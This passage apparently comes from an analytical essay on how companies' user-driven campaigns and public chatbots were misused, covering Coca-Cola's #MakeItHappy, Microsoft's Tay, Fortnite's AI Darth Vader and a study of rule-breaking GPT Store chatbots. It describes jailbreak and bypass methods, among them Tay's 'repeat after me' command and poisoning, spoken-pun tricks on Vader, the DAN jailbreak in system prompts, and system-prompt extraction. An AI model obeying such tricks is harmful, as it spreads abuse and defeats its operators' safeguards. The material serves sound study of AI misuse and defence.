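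The sales figures therefore can't show that the contest sold any Tahoes. They are better evidence against the claim that the attack ads wrecked the car's launch, since a large loss of buyers would probably have been visible in them. Chevrolet could have learned more by tracking how many contest visitors bought a car, but Rose reports no such result.

Sales are also no answer to the Adweek columnist Catharine Taylor's objection to the choice of product, which she made in a comment on CultureBy's post. She wrote that Chevrolet had wanted to present the new Tahoe as more environmentally responsible, but the attack ads had drowned out that message, and she learned of it only while researching her column. Many people already blamed the brand for global warming, and Chevrolet had given them the tools to say so. She thought it could have foreseen the result. CultureBy's author agreed, but thought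 a brand had to accept some controversy if it wanted the public to take part.

### How #MakeItHappy worked

Coca-Cola launched its campaign with a commercial during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, on 1 February 2015. The company announced that it wanted to tackle negativity on the internet, and asked Twitter users to help. The process had four steps:

1. A user who found an unpleasant tweet replied to it with the hashtag #MakeItHappy.
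2. Coca-Cola's program detected the hashtag and copied the words of the unpleasant tweet.
3. The program arranged those words into a picture, such as a balloon dog or a palm tree in sunglasses.
4. Coca-Cola's own account, @CocaCola, posted the picture to the user with a fixed message: "We turned the hate you found into something happy."

Pictures made of typed characters are known as ASCII art, after an old standard for encoding text. An invented insult arranged as a ball might look like this:

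```
        your
    cat is ugly
  and your haircut
    is even worse
        sorry
```

The design was flawed because the words remained legible. Users could not choose the shape or the message, but they supplied all the text, and the program changed only its layout. Anyone could get Coca-Cola to publish a sentence by tweeting it and replying with the hashtag. Like FormMail, the program was a confused deputy that let strangers use the company's right to post from @CocaCola.

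### Gawker's bot

Gawker, a gossip and news site critical of advertising, noticed this almost at once. Read, one of its editors at the time, told the story eight years later in his newsletter and quoted the original post. His colleague Caity Weaver tested the program with a well-known fourteen-word white nationalist slogan, and @CocaCola posted it in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker admitted in the original post that it had asked for the picture, though some news reports described the site as merely coming across it.

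Adam Pash, who ran Gawker's editorial labs, then built a Twitter bot called @MeinCoke. It tweeted the opening of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* one line at a time, adding the hashtag to each tweet. Coca-Cola's program replied with pictures, including a cat playing the drums and a pirate ship with a face on its sails. Read published the results under the headline "Make Hitler Happy: The Beginning of Mein Kampf, as Told by Coca-Cola".

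Accounts of how long this lasted differ. The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015) gives a couple of hours on the Tuesday morning. The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* reports that it ran for several hours before the company's social media team noticed. Read remembers about half a day, but warns that his memory of the order of events is hazy. Two of the replies to @MeinCoke in The Daily Meal's *Coca-Cola Learns A Lesson About Automated Marketing* (2015) are dated Monday 2 February, so the bot may have started a day earlier than the Guardian reported. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, reported that the bot got fourteen lines into the book. By all of these accounts, serious misuse began within two days of the launch, whereas Chevrolet's attack ads took eighteen days to become widely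 known.

Other people also provoked Coca-Cola. Feldman (2015), in *Coke Ends #MakeItHappy Campaign After Gawker’s Hitler Trolling*, wrote that most people were using the hashtag to do so, but he gave two examples and no count, so this is an impression. His examples show that @CocaCola was still replying automatically to other users on 4 February, after it had stopped answering Gawker's bot.

### Coca-Cola's response

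Coca-Cola deleted the tweets and suspended the campaign, on Wednesday according to the Guardian and on Thursday according to Rothenberg's *In the US, Coca-Cola pulls #MakeItHappy after Hitler prank*. In a statement to Adweek, the company blamed Gawker and called the bot "a perfect example of the pervasive online negativity" that the campaign was meant to address. It told Business Insider that it had always intended to stop after Wednesday. If so, Gawker cut very little from the planned campaign, and the damage was mainly bad publicity.

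Many people took the company's side. Read was surprised by how angry the advertising press and ordinary Twitter users were with Gawker. Gawker's own advertising department was furious too. The head of the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, thought it would be a mistake for Coca-Cola to abandon the campaign, according to the Jewish news agency JTA (2015). But the company still had a practical problem, because the same program would have posted the next passage anyone sent it.

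Coca-Cola had at least two reasons to expect the trick. Three months earlier, the New England Patriots, an American football team, had apologized after people tricked an automated team account into tweeting a racial slur. Coca-Cola also already kept a long blocklist for bottles it printed with customers' names, so O'Reilly, in *Coke pulls #MakeItHappy Twitter campaign*, found the lack of preparation odd.

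A blocklist would have worked badly here. The campaign asked for hateful text, so a filter strict enough to stop it would have rejected much of what users were supposed to send. The filter would also have missed some of what Gawker got Coca-Cola to post, such as Hitler's remark that his father had been a conscientious civil servant, which contains no offensive word. A safer program would have discarded the user's words and replied with a picture made of Coca-Cola's own text.

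### Why one campaign survived

Both companies received hostile material, but Coca-Cola published it under its own name. The @CocaCola account posted each picture with a cheerful message, so a screenshot looked like something the company had chosen to post. Chevrolet hosted the Tahoe ads, but they were entries in a public contest, so a viewer who read that the car would melt the ice caps was unlikely to think Chevrolet had written the line.

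The companies had also prepared for different things. If its managers are to be believed, Chevrolet expected critics and had decided what to do about them. Coca-Cola had asked people for hateful text, so it certainly expected to receive some, but it apparently did not expect anyone to send it in order to see Coca-Cola repeat it.

Neither company seems to have had people approve every item before it appeared, at least at first. This mattered less to Chevrolet, because it could remove a vulgar entry later and its staff still chose the winner. At Coca-Cola, the automatic post was the finished product. An employee who checked each picture before it was posted would very likely have stopped the bot at its first or second line, but replies would have been slower and many people would have had to read insults as their job.

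The material differed too. Chevrolet could answer a complaint about fuel economy by citing the Tahoe's mileage, and some customers might side with it, but no company can usefully debate a passage from *Mein Kampf* that it has just posted as a picture. Two campaigns are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. But leaving the pictures up, as Chevrolet did with the critical ads, would not have helped Coca-Cola, because it would have continued to publish Hitler's words under its own name.

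### Four hundred moves for a chicken

Burger King had avoided the problem in 2004 with its "subservient chicken". Visitors to a website typed a command, and a man in a chicken suit appeared to obey it. Rose explains that he could perform only 400 moves, all recorded in advance.

Visitors could type anything, as they could in a Tahoe caption, but their text only selected a film. Burger King could watch all 400 films before the launch and remove any it disliked, so no command, however obscene, could produce a film that the company had not approved. This is an allowlist applied to the output, so the company does not have to judge what users type. Someone could still photograph an offensive command beside a harmless film, but it would be clear that the visitor had written the command.

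Fixed parts protect a company only if users can't add words to them, and that limit keeps users from making anything new. Chevrolet's clips and soundtracks were as fixed as the chicken's moves, but users could write their own captions. Without captions, the worst possible Tahoe ad would have been a dull one, but people would have had little reason to enter.

### Words on shoes and bottles

Companies that print customers' words on products have more time to check them. In 2001, Jonah Peretti, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to order a pair of Nike shoes personalized with the word "sweatshop". Nike refused. Bosman recalls that Peretti's long exchange of emails with the company then leaked onto the web and spread widely. The refusal brought the criticism to far more people than one pair of shoes would have. Chevrolet feared the same result if it censored its contest.

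Coca-Cola's blocklist for personalized bottles blocked some harmless text and missed some offensive names. O'Reilly reports that in South Africa, the company's website blocked the word "gay" until complaints led Coca-Cola to change it. Later in 2015, Read, still annoyed about the reaction to Gawker's bot, tested the list by ordering bottles labelled "Share a Coke with" followed by a name. The system refused Hitler and Osama but accepted Himmler, Goering and Usama, and the company printed all three bottles.

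Read took the refusals as a sign that Coca-Cola had learned from February, but O'Reilly's article shows that the company already had a blocklist before then. The list stopped the most obvious names but missed close substitutes, including another spelling of a name it already contained. The consequences were slight because each printed bottle went to the person who ordered it, not to the company's Twitter followers. Read kept his three bottles on a shelf in his apartment until he moved out in 2023.

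### The campaigns nobody remembers

The Himmler bottle might never have become public if Read had not been clearing out his apartment. Most accounts of customization going wrong were published because of a similar accident or because the misuse was funny or shocking enough to report. A week after Coca-Cola's suspension, the trade publication Digiday ran a list called *5 of the biggest bot fails by brands on Twitter*. Such a list can show how these failures happen but not how often, because it leaves out every automated campaign that ran without trouble.

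The Tahoe contest is itself remembered selectively. The management magazine strategy+business called it a "prime example" of consumer advertising that backfired, although most of the entries were friendly and Chevrolet was pleased with the result. The same article reports that commercials made by consumers had received the best ratings for four years in a business school's annual review of Super Bowl advertising. Those ratings are also biased, because only the ads that companies pick from their contests reach the Super Bowl.

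Two earlier contests are less useful as comparisons because too little is known about them. In 2004 the shoe company Converse invited people to send in 24-second films, the best of which might appear on its website or on television. Bosman reports about 1,500 submissions and judges that the contest worked as intended. Rose, writing eight months later, reports about 2,000. In 2005 Chevrolet asked for photos and videos promoting the HHR, a smaller SUV with a retro design, and almost 1,300 people responded. Neither writer mentions a hostile entry in either contest. There may have been none, or the companies may have received some and not shown them.

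Hostile entries probably were rarer at Converse. Mike Shine, creative director of the agency that came up with the contest, told Rose that few brands had Converse's connection with its customers, and he doubted that people felt much attachment to the Tahoe. Making a film also takes far more work than typing a caption over someone else's footage, which discourages people who only want to play a joke. The Tahoe site removed that obstacle and received about fifteen times as many entries in four weeks as Converse had in two years.

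The HHR contest encouraged Chevrolet to try the idea on the Tahoe, but it was too small to show much about the risk of hostile ads. Even if none of its 1,300 entries was hostile, the true rate could still have been one in 430. At that rate, a contest of that size would have no hostile entries about one time in twenty. The same rate would have produced about 70 attack ads among the Tahoe contest's 30,000 entries, more than the four dozen that CultureBy counted on YouTube. This estimate assumes that the two cars were equally likely to attract hostile ads, but the Tahoe was much more likely to.

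## Public chatbot characters: Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and Fortnite's Darth Vader in 2025

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an American chatbot, on Twitter, and withdrew it about 16 hours later because it was posting racist abuse. Like Chevrolet before the Tahoe contest, Microsoft had been encouraged by an earlier success. XiaoIce, Tay's Chinese counterpart, launched in May 2014 and had talked with millions of people without a comparable scandal. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its video game Fortnite. Players got the character to swear within an hour and a half, but Epic fixed it the same morning and later gave players tools to build their own talking characters.

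### What people could do with Tay

Tay wrote short, slangy messages like a 19-year-old American woman on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) explains that Microsoft's engineers trained it on anonymized public data and material by professional comedians. They planned for it to learn more language from the people it talked to, so anything a user typed might affect what Tay later wrote to someone else.

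Users also had more direct controls. If someone typed "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever they wrote next. If someone sent a photograph, Tay would circle a face and add a caption. The repeat command was in effect a template with no fixed text, and the user's words appeared under Tay's name, much as Coca-Cola's #MakeItHappy program had published strangers' words a year earlier.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to bait Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues. The user then gave the repeat command and got the remark. People at Microsoft told the site that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Whatever kept Tay from composing the remark evidently did not apply when it repeated a user's words. Users also abused the photo game by sending a picture of Hitler.

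### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay went online on 23 March 2016 and posted banter and weak jokes for the first few hours. Then someone posted a link to its account on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and urged others to send Tay racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic messages. More people joined in once they saw that Tay would post almost anything.

Tay's tweets soon included Holocaust denial, a wish that feminists would "burn in hell" and a call for genocide that contained racial slurs. In at least one case, a user prompted Tay to insult a specific person, Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of the online harassment campaign Gamergate. Quinn posted a screenshot and wrote that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed.

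Microsoft's staff apparently tried to correct Tay while it was running. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that after many attempts to make Tay praise Gamergate, it began answering questions about Gamergate with nearly identical lines about equality. Microsoft also deleted offensive tweets and blocked some of the users responsible, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. By the time Tay signed off shortly after midnight, it had gained more than 50,000 followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), and posted more than 96,000 tweets.

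*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports an expert's suggestions for what Microsoft could have done: block a list of terms, narrow the range of replies, or have people moderate Tay by hand for the first few days. Moderation would have been practical even for 96,000 tweets, which over 16 hours is about 100 a minute. At three seconds per tweet, five people could have kept up with the average, though Microsoft might have needed fifteen or twenty to cover breaks and busy periods. Tay would have answered more slowly, but a company of Microsoft's size could have managed that for a few days.

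A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The bot tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second until Microsoft took it down again. In December 2016, Microsoft released a replacement, Zo, designed to shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious topics, and to leave if the user kept pressing.

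### Repetition and learning

Much of the evidence suggests that users simply told Tay to repeat hateful messages, although many reports said they had taught an innocent program to hate. *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) reports that a search through Tay's tweets found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat.

flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security blogger's analysis of tens of thousands of tweets, reports that users almost always dictated Tay's offensive statements with a "repeat after me" command. They then posted screenshots that left out the command, so Tay seemed to have come up with the words itself. The post also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who traced the command to ALICE, an old rule-based chatbot library, or to something similar. By his account, Microsoft had forgotten to remove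 a rule, and the command had nothing to do with machine learning. But Thomas was working from outside Microsoft, which did not say what the flaw was.

Tay generated some of its offensive tweets without being told to repeat a user's words. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It called the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a woman in another. When asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay said it was made up. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* warns against reading such an answer as a belief, since Tay was only reproducing patterns and associations in its data.

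IEEE Spectrum takes the Gervais answer as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. So does MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to its entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, attackers used the repeat command to get abusive phrases into Tay's training data, and Tay then used those phrases in conversations with innocent users. This would be more serious than making Tay repeat phrases on command, because the attackers could then reach people who had never typed the command.

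Tay may have learned from users' abuse, but neither source gives evidence that would settle this. Tay could have taken the Gervais line from what users wrote that day, or put it together from the public data Microsoft used before the launch, which the company described as cleaned and filtered. Someone would have to ask Tay the same question before and after the abuse, or examine Microsoft's records of what it learned and when, to tell which. Dictation explains most of the known cases, and learning may explain some of the rest.

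The two also need different fixes. A programmer can delete a command in minutes. If a chatbot has learned abuse from its users, the company has to find and remove what it learned. The company then has to either check new material before the chatbot learns from it or stop the chatbot from learning from strangers.

### How Microsoft explained the failure

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. In a statement quoted by The Verge, it called Tay a machine learning project and described some of the replies as "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In another, quoted by DW, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday it apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), where Peter Lee, the head of its research division, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry", that a coordinated attack had exploited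 a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight".

The attack seems to have been at least loosely coordinated, since people organized it on message boards. But one person could make Tay post a slur with a single command. The coordination affected the number of such tweets and perhaps how soon they began.

Lee also wrote that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay under many conditions to make conversations with it "a positive experience". That wording suggests that the testers mostly checked whether people would enjoy talking to Tay, and spent less effort on what a hostile user could do with it. A tester trying to embarrass Microsoft would probably have tried "repeat after me" early on.

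Lee's broader defence was that a company cannot fully predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes". That is generally fair, but this form of misuse was already public knowledge, and Microsoft could have learned from other companies' mistakes. Gawker had used the same basic method on the same social network to make Coca-Cola's account repeat *Mein Kampf* thirteen months before Tay.

### Why XiaoIce was poor evidence

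Lee said Microsoft had hoped to repeat the success of the chatbot XiaoIce. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people in China turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and "never saw anything like this".

In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), XiaoIce's developers Zhou, Li and colleagues report that they kept the chatbot polite by carefully cleaning both the databases from which it drew replies and the text they used to train it. They also wrote a reply by hand for it to use in place of anything improper. Most of its special skills, such as booking tickets, followed hand-written rules.

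XiaoIce's developers chose its personality with abusive users in mind. They collected the conversations of millions of people and labeled each person "desired" or not, depending on whether the conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl. Tay's character was 19, but being close to the same age did not keep abusive users away.

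The paper appeared more than two years after Tay, so it doesn't show which of these safeguards XiaoIce had in 2016 or which Tay lacked. It gives a figure of more than 660 million for XiaoIce's users but none for how many tried to misuse it. Zhou and colleagues also admit that no such method is complete, since even a plain "yes" can be offensive, depending on the question.

The setting probably mattered as much as the safeguards. *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), a post on a Harvard course website, points out how exposed Tay was on a public medium. When someone coaxes a slur out of a chatbot on Twitter, thousands of people can see it and try it themselves, whereas a private chat has no audience. Private misuse is also less likely to make the news, so XiaoIce's record may look cleaner than it was. The Harvard post speculates that differences in free speech played a part too. Chinese users may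 have had more reason to watch what they typed.

Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but any of them would have made XiaoIce a poor guide to Tay. The probability that a user will misuse a chatbot depends on the chatbot, who the users are, and what they gain from misusing it. Microsoft could not have estimated that probability for Twitter from polite conversations on Chinese messaging apps, however many there were.

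### How Epic built and guarded Darth Vader

Fortnite is an online battle game popular with children. From 16 May 2025, players who defeated Darth Vader, the villain of the Star Wars films, could recruit him to their squad, hold down a button and talk to him through a microphone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model wrote each reply, and artificial-voice software from ElevenLabs read it aloud in the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who had played Vader and who died in 2024. His family had agreed to the use of his voice.

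Players could talk to Vader but not write his standing instructions, so making him swear was closer to jailbreaking than to misusing a customization tool. The incident is still useful to compare with Tay, because both companies offered a branded character to an anonymous crowd that wanted to see what it would say.

An Epic representative described the safeguards to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. There were three layers:

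1. Gemini has its own safety settings, which the company using it can adjust.
2. Epic wrote a system prompt that told the model how to play Vader and what to avoid.
3. Epic added filters to stop replies that broke its community rules or might harm players.

Someone who examined the game's code found a list of forbidden subjects that included politics, sexual language, negative body image and human trafficking. According to a leak quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025), Vader also had a rule to "never say or repeat any offensive word". Microsoft apparently gave Tay no such rule, or none that applied to the repeat command.

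Epic also blocked children from talking to Vader until a parent or guardian agreed. The Walt Disney Company, which owns Star Wars, specified that this applied to players under 13 or under their country's age of digital consent. If a player repeatedly tried to make Vader break the rules, he left the squad and the player could not recruit him again in that session. The penalty is light because the player can recruit him again in a new session.

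Players could report anything they thought Vader shouldn't have said. Epic needed those reports because, according to Disney's announcement, it did not store the audio or transcripts of conversations. That protected children's privacy, but Epic could not count how often Vader had sworn in past conversations.

### The first morning

According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7:00 US Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking what food he was eating. Vader repeated her two swear words and told her that such vulgarity did not become her.

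The model's reply stayed in character and even criticized the swearing, but in doing so it broke the rule against repeating offensive words. Epic has not explained why its filters missed this. A filter based on a reply's overall meaning might well pass a rebuke, whereas a simple blocklist would have caught the word before it reached the voice software.

About forty minutes later, another player posted a clip in which Vader used a slur against gay men. The player had asked about British slang for cigarettes, which includes the same word. GamesRadar+ was unsure whether the clip was genuine, but Epic's reply showed that it was. Epic said that Vader was responding to the player's prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had fixed this too.

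Players also used an old playground joke, a made-up name that looks ordinary in writing but sounds obscene when spoken. Epic's design was vulnerable to this because Gemini produced text and a separate program turned it into speech, so a filter that checked only the text would miss the obscenity.

Some of the awkward replies were not rude. In one clip, Vader stood near an officially licensed Jeep and told a player that the Force was a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler. No safety filter would block that reply, although the carmaker might have wanted it blocked.

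Taylor-Hill, in *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite*, thought that Epic was responding quickly but that players kept finding ways around the rules. The OECD lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents as *Fortnite AI Incident* (2025). The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, refers to racist slurs, whereas the gaming press describes a homophobic one.

### Comparing the damage

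| | Tay (2016) | Darth Vader (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First known misuse | Within a few hours | Within 90 minutes |
| Worst known output | Call for genocide, Holocaust denial, insult to a named person | Swearing, a homophobic slur |
| Who received it | Anyone on Twitter, including the targets | The player's squad, then viewers of the clips |
| First repair | Withdrawal after about 16 hours | A fix within 30 minutes, by Epic's account |
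| What followed | A more restricted replacement | More fixes, then a tool for making similar characters |

Users misused Darth Vader sooner after launch than they had misused Tay, even though Vader's safeguards were much better. The time to first misuse depends heavily on how many people are trying, and by 2025 tricking chatbots was a familiar pastime. Game File found the internet "loaded with people testing what they can make Vader say". Streamers had an extra incentive because clips of Vader swearing were popular.

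The severity differed far more, partly because Gemini was a much more capable model with safety training and Epic had told it which subjects to avoid. Vader also did not post to a public account. Most of the people who first heard the slur had been trying to get Vader to say it, whereas Quinn received Tay's insult without asking for anything. Epic also chose not to store conversations, so Vader could not learn from one player's abuse and repeat it in another player's game.

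Both characters were vulnerable because they repeated users' words. Tay repeated what users dictated, and Vader repeated a swear word to condemn it. A direct command to repeat something no longer works on better models, but they still need to mention a user's words to answer them, and users can share a clip of any such mention.

### Speed of repair as a measure

Epic told a reporter that it had pushed a hotfix, a repair to a running game, "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". If players triggered an offensive reply 200 times an hour, they would get 100 such replies before a fix after 30 minutes, compared with 3,200 before a fix after 16 hours. The real difference would be larger, because the rate rises once people start copying a clip.

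The public timeline doesn't confirm the 30-minute figure. Epic announced the fix at 11:19, when the swearing clip had been circulating for nearly three hours. Epic may have made the fix much earlier. If so, it was probably in place by about nine o'clock, and the clip of the slur appeared afterward. The player might have recorded the slur before the fix, but more likely the first fix covered the kind of swearing Loserfruit had provoked and not the cigarette trick.

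A company can fix each failure quickly and still have new ones all morning. Repair time is most informative when reported with the number of repairs the company needed and whether the same trick worked again when reworded. It should be measured from the first misuse, which the company may not know about, rather than from the first complaint. Epic could spot the misuse of Vader unusually easily because the people responsible published the evidence within minutes. If a player had quietly used the character to upset a younger teammate, Epic would not have known unless somebody reported it.

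A quick fix also helps more with some harms than with others. Players who heard Vader swear suffered little, and the next players didn't hear it. The fix couldn't remove the clips, which stayed online as copies of the Tahoe attack ads had. That was tolerable for a joke, but it wouldn't be for output that injured someone the first time it appeared.

### Whether Vader was a success

PC Gamer considered the launch a clear failure. Epic and Disney, two very rich companies, had put one of the world's best-known characters into a game for all ages, and players got past the safeguards with schoolyard tricks. The magazine asked who could trust such products with anything if even these companies couldn't prevent this. It also found the use of the actor's voice for those words disrespectful, since he had died the year before and his family had hoped to please fans of all ages.

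Epic, however, presented Vader at its June 2025 conference as an example of "responsibly embracing emerging technologies", according to Dexerto's *Fortnite gives players Darth Vader AI tech to create talking NPCs*. Epic Games' *State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators* (2025) announced that the company would share the underlying technology with players who build their own games inside Fortnite. Announcing this within weeks of Vader's launch suggests that Epic did not regard the launch as a disaster, though it had also invested in the technology and had reason to present it well.

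On the known facts, Epic has the better case. The damage was a few rude clips, young children could not talk to Vader without a parent's permission, and the publicity may have helped the game. PC Gamer is right that the filters did not prevent the first failures, but it was never realistic to expect them to prevent every failure by a character that improvises answers to a large crowd. Epic's case is weaker because nobody outside the company knows how often the character failed, and Epic kept no transcripts from which to work it out.

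Epic was more cautious when it released "Conversations" in April 2026, a tool that lets creators define a talking character in as few as twenty lines of instructions. Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launch AI Voice NPCs via Gemini & ElevenLabs in Fortnite UEFN* (2026) reports that creators could at first use it only in a test environment and could not publish the results. A new rule forbade characters that give medical advice or simulate romance. People who tried to bypass the filters risked a permanent ban, a much harsher penalty than losing Vader for one session. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* adds that Epic now receives a text log of the conversation when a player reports a character.

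Epic's own staff wrote Vader's instructions, so the company only had to worry about what players said to him. Epic also has to worry about the instructions in Conversations, because its users write them.

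## Chatbots built by users: OpenAI's GPT Store and Character.AI

OpenAI began letting users write a chatbot's standing instructions in November 2023. Within two months people had created over three million custom chatbots, called GPTs, and in January 2024 the company opened the GPT Store, a public catalogue of them. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues) searched the store and judged that about one chatbot in 370 broke OpenAI's rules. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on three sensitive subjects and got a forbidden answer from more than half. On Character.AI, a service built around user-made characters, the best-documented problem was characters that imitated real people, including murdered teenagers.

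### From instructions to a public listing

To make a GPT about roses, a gardener would give it a name, a description and a few conversation starters, which are sample questions visitors see when they open it. She would then write the system prompt, such as "Answer as a patient head gardener, and ask about the soil first." She could also upload a pruning guide for the model to consult.

If she wanted the chatbot to answer questions about the weather, she could add an "action", a connection to an outside service of her choice. When a visitor asked whether to prune tomorrow, the model would request the forecast from a weather service and use it to write an answer. OpenAI does not let builders read visitors' conversations, but an action may send parts of them to the outside service. The company warns that it doesn't audit or control how those services use the data.

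To publish a GPT, a builder may have to verify a name or website, choose a category and supply a privacy policy for every public action, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. When the store launched, OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* described review by both people and automated systems. The current help page mentions only automatic checks before publication.

A builder whose chatbot fails the checks can change it and try again, appeal, or keep it private. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the builder cannot edit or share the chatbot during an appeal, but may still be able to use it. So the review mostly limits who else can use a chatbot, and does little to stop its builder from using it. Builders can edit a GPT after publishing it, so a check at publication covers only the first version unless OpenAI repeats the check.

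### How Shen and colleagues searched the store

The store's front page showed only about 200 chatbots. To find the rest, Shen and colleagues wrote a program that entered the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box and saved the results. It repeated the search every two weeks from 26 March 2024, and by 23 October it had collected 755,297 chatbots.

The researchers could not read that many listings themselves, so they gave each chatbot's name, description and conversation starters to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, with a summary of what OpenAI forbids. The model returned a risk score between 0 and 1 for each type of violation, and the researchers averaged the scores from three attempts. They also tried two simpler programs that compared the wording of listings with the wording of the rules, but these were right only about half the time. Comparing wording can fail because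 a tool for detecting fake news and a tool for writing it can have very similar descriptions.

The researchers labelled 459 chatbots by hand to choose a cut-off score, and found that 0.70 gave the best balance between false alarms and misses. In the whole collection, 3,166 chatbots reached that score. Two of the researchers read all of those listings and counted a chatbot as misused only if both agreed. That left 2,051 chatbots, or 0.27% of the collection, made by 1,634 builders.

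### What the misused chatbots were for

| Category | Chatbots | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | Hacking, disguising a computer from an online game |
| Fraud | 544 | Rewriting AI text so that detectors miss it |
| Economic harm | 338 | Gambling, especially sports betting |
| Pornography | 174 | Erotic chat, adult videos |
| Physical harm | 156 | Weapons and warfare |
| Malware | 148 | Writing malicious code |
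| Hate speech | 123 | Insults, imitations of the influencer Andrew Tate |
| Privacy violation | 50 | Finding people's personal details |
| Political lobbying | 26 | Campaign material |
| Government decisions | 8 | Immigration and asylum cases |

The numbers add up to 2,277 because some chatbots broke more than one rule. The researchers also looked for sexual material involving children and found none.

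Many of these chatbots were less harmful than their category names suggest. A betting adviser counts as economic harm because OpenAI prohibited gambling tools, although sports betting is legal in many countries. Many of the chatbots in the fraud category were for students and writers who wanted to hide their use of AI. OpenAI's rules forbade all of these chatbots, so they were adversarial repurposing, but 2,051 is not a count of dangerous chatbots.

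The earliest of these misused chatbots dates from 7 November 2023, the day after OpenAI introduced GPTs. On 11 January 2024, the day after the store opened, one builder created 97 chatbots in four hours, all for getting AI-written text past detectors. But 92% of the builders who made a misused chatbot made only one. The other 125 builders made about a quarter of the total, so banning every repeat offender would have left most of the misused chatbots in the store.

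Use of these misused chatbots was even more concentrated. They had held an average of 361 conversations each, which implies about 740,000 in total. One chatbot, which rewrote AI text to avoid detection and ranked 18th in the store's writing category, had held 300,000 of them. Its purpose was clear from its listing, and OpenAI could have prevented about 40% of the recorded use by removing it.

### What the chatbots did when asked

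A chatbot whose listing states a forbidden purpose may not be able to carry it out, so Shen and colleagues tested the 1,314 misused chatbots that had conversation starters written by their builders. They sent the chatbots these starters and used another model to judge whether each reply answered the question or refused.

Most of the chatbots answered, but the model's safety training still had some effect. Among chatbots that used no tools, those in the malware category answered 84% of the time, those in the fraud category 59% and those in the hate speech category only 46%. A builder could write a system prompt for a hate-speech chatbot and get it into the store, yet the model might still refuse more than half of the questions the builder had chosen to advertise it.

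Some builders got around the refusals by putting a jailbreak in the system prompt. One chatbot offered to explain how to cross a border without permission, a question the ordinary GPT-4o refused to answer. When the researchers tricked the chatbot into revealing its instructions, they found a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play a character called DAN, for "doing anything now".

Users also got around the safety training by connecting chatbots to outside services. One chatbot offered Japanese adult videos through a connection to DMM, a site open only to visitors in Japan. Safety training affects what a model writes, but the videos came from DMM, and the chatbot only had to fetch and display them. The connection also bypassed DMM's regional restriction.

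Builders of misused chatbots connected them to outside services more often than other builders did (4.4% of the time, compared with 2.6%). In the illegal activity category, chatbots that used an outside service answered every question, while those without tools answered 77%. But only 49 test conversations across all categories used an outside service, and in the fraud and economic harm categories the connections often returned an error. The DMM case clearly shows how an outside service can defeat safety training, although there is too little data to tell how much such services usually help users get around it. About three-quarters of all the conversations used no tools, so closing off outside services would have stopped only a small part of the misuse.

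### Removal, and five builders who came back

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused chatbots to OpenAI. When their program next searched the store two weeks later, 1,316 (73%) of them were gone. More disappeared over the following weeks. The researchers reported another 247 in November.

OpenAI responded quickly to a long list, but the list reflects badly on the earlier review because many of the chatbots had been in the store for months. The researchers identified them from public listings using one of OpenAI's cheapest models and two human readers, while OpenAI had the same listings and could also read the system prompts. The number of removals stayed steady throughout the period, except for a spike after the researchers' report.

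The researchers found five builders who made a similar chatbot after their first was removed. One had published "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" in May 2024. It disappeared around the end of July, and on 3 August the same builder published "Vortex GPT", dropping only "[JAILBROKEN]" from the name.

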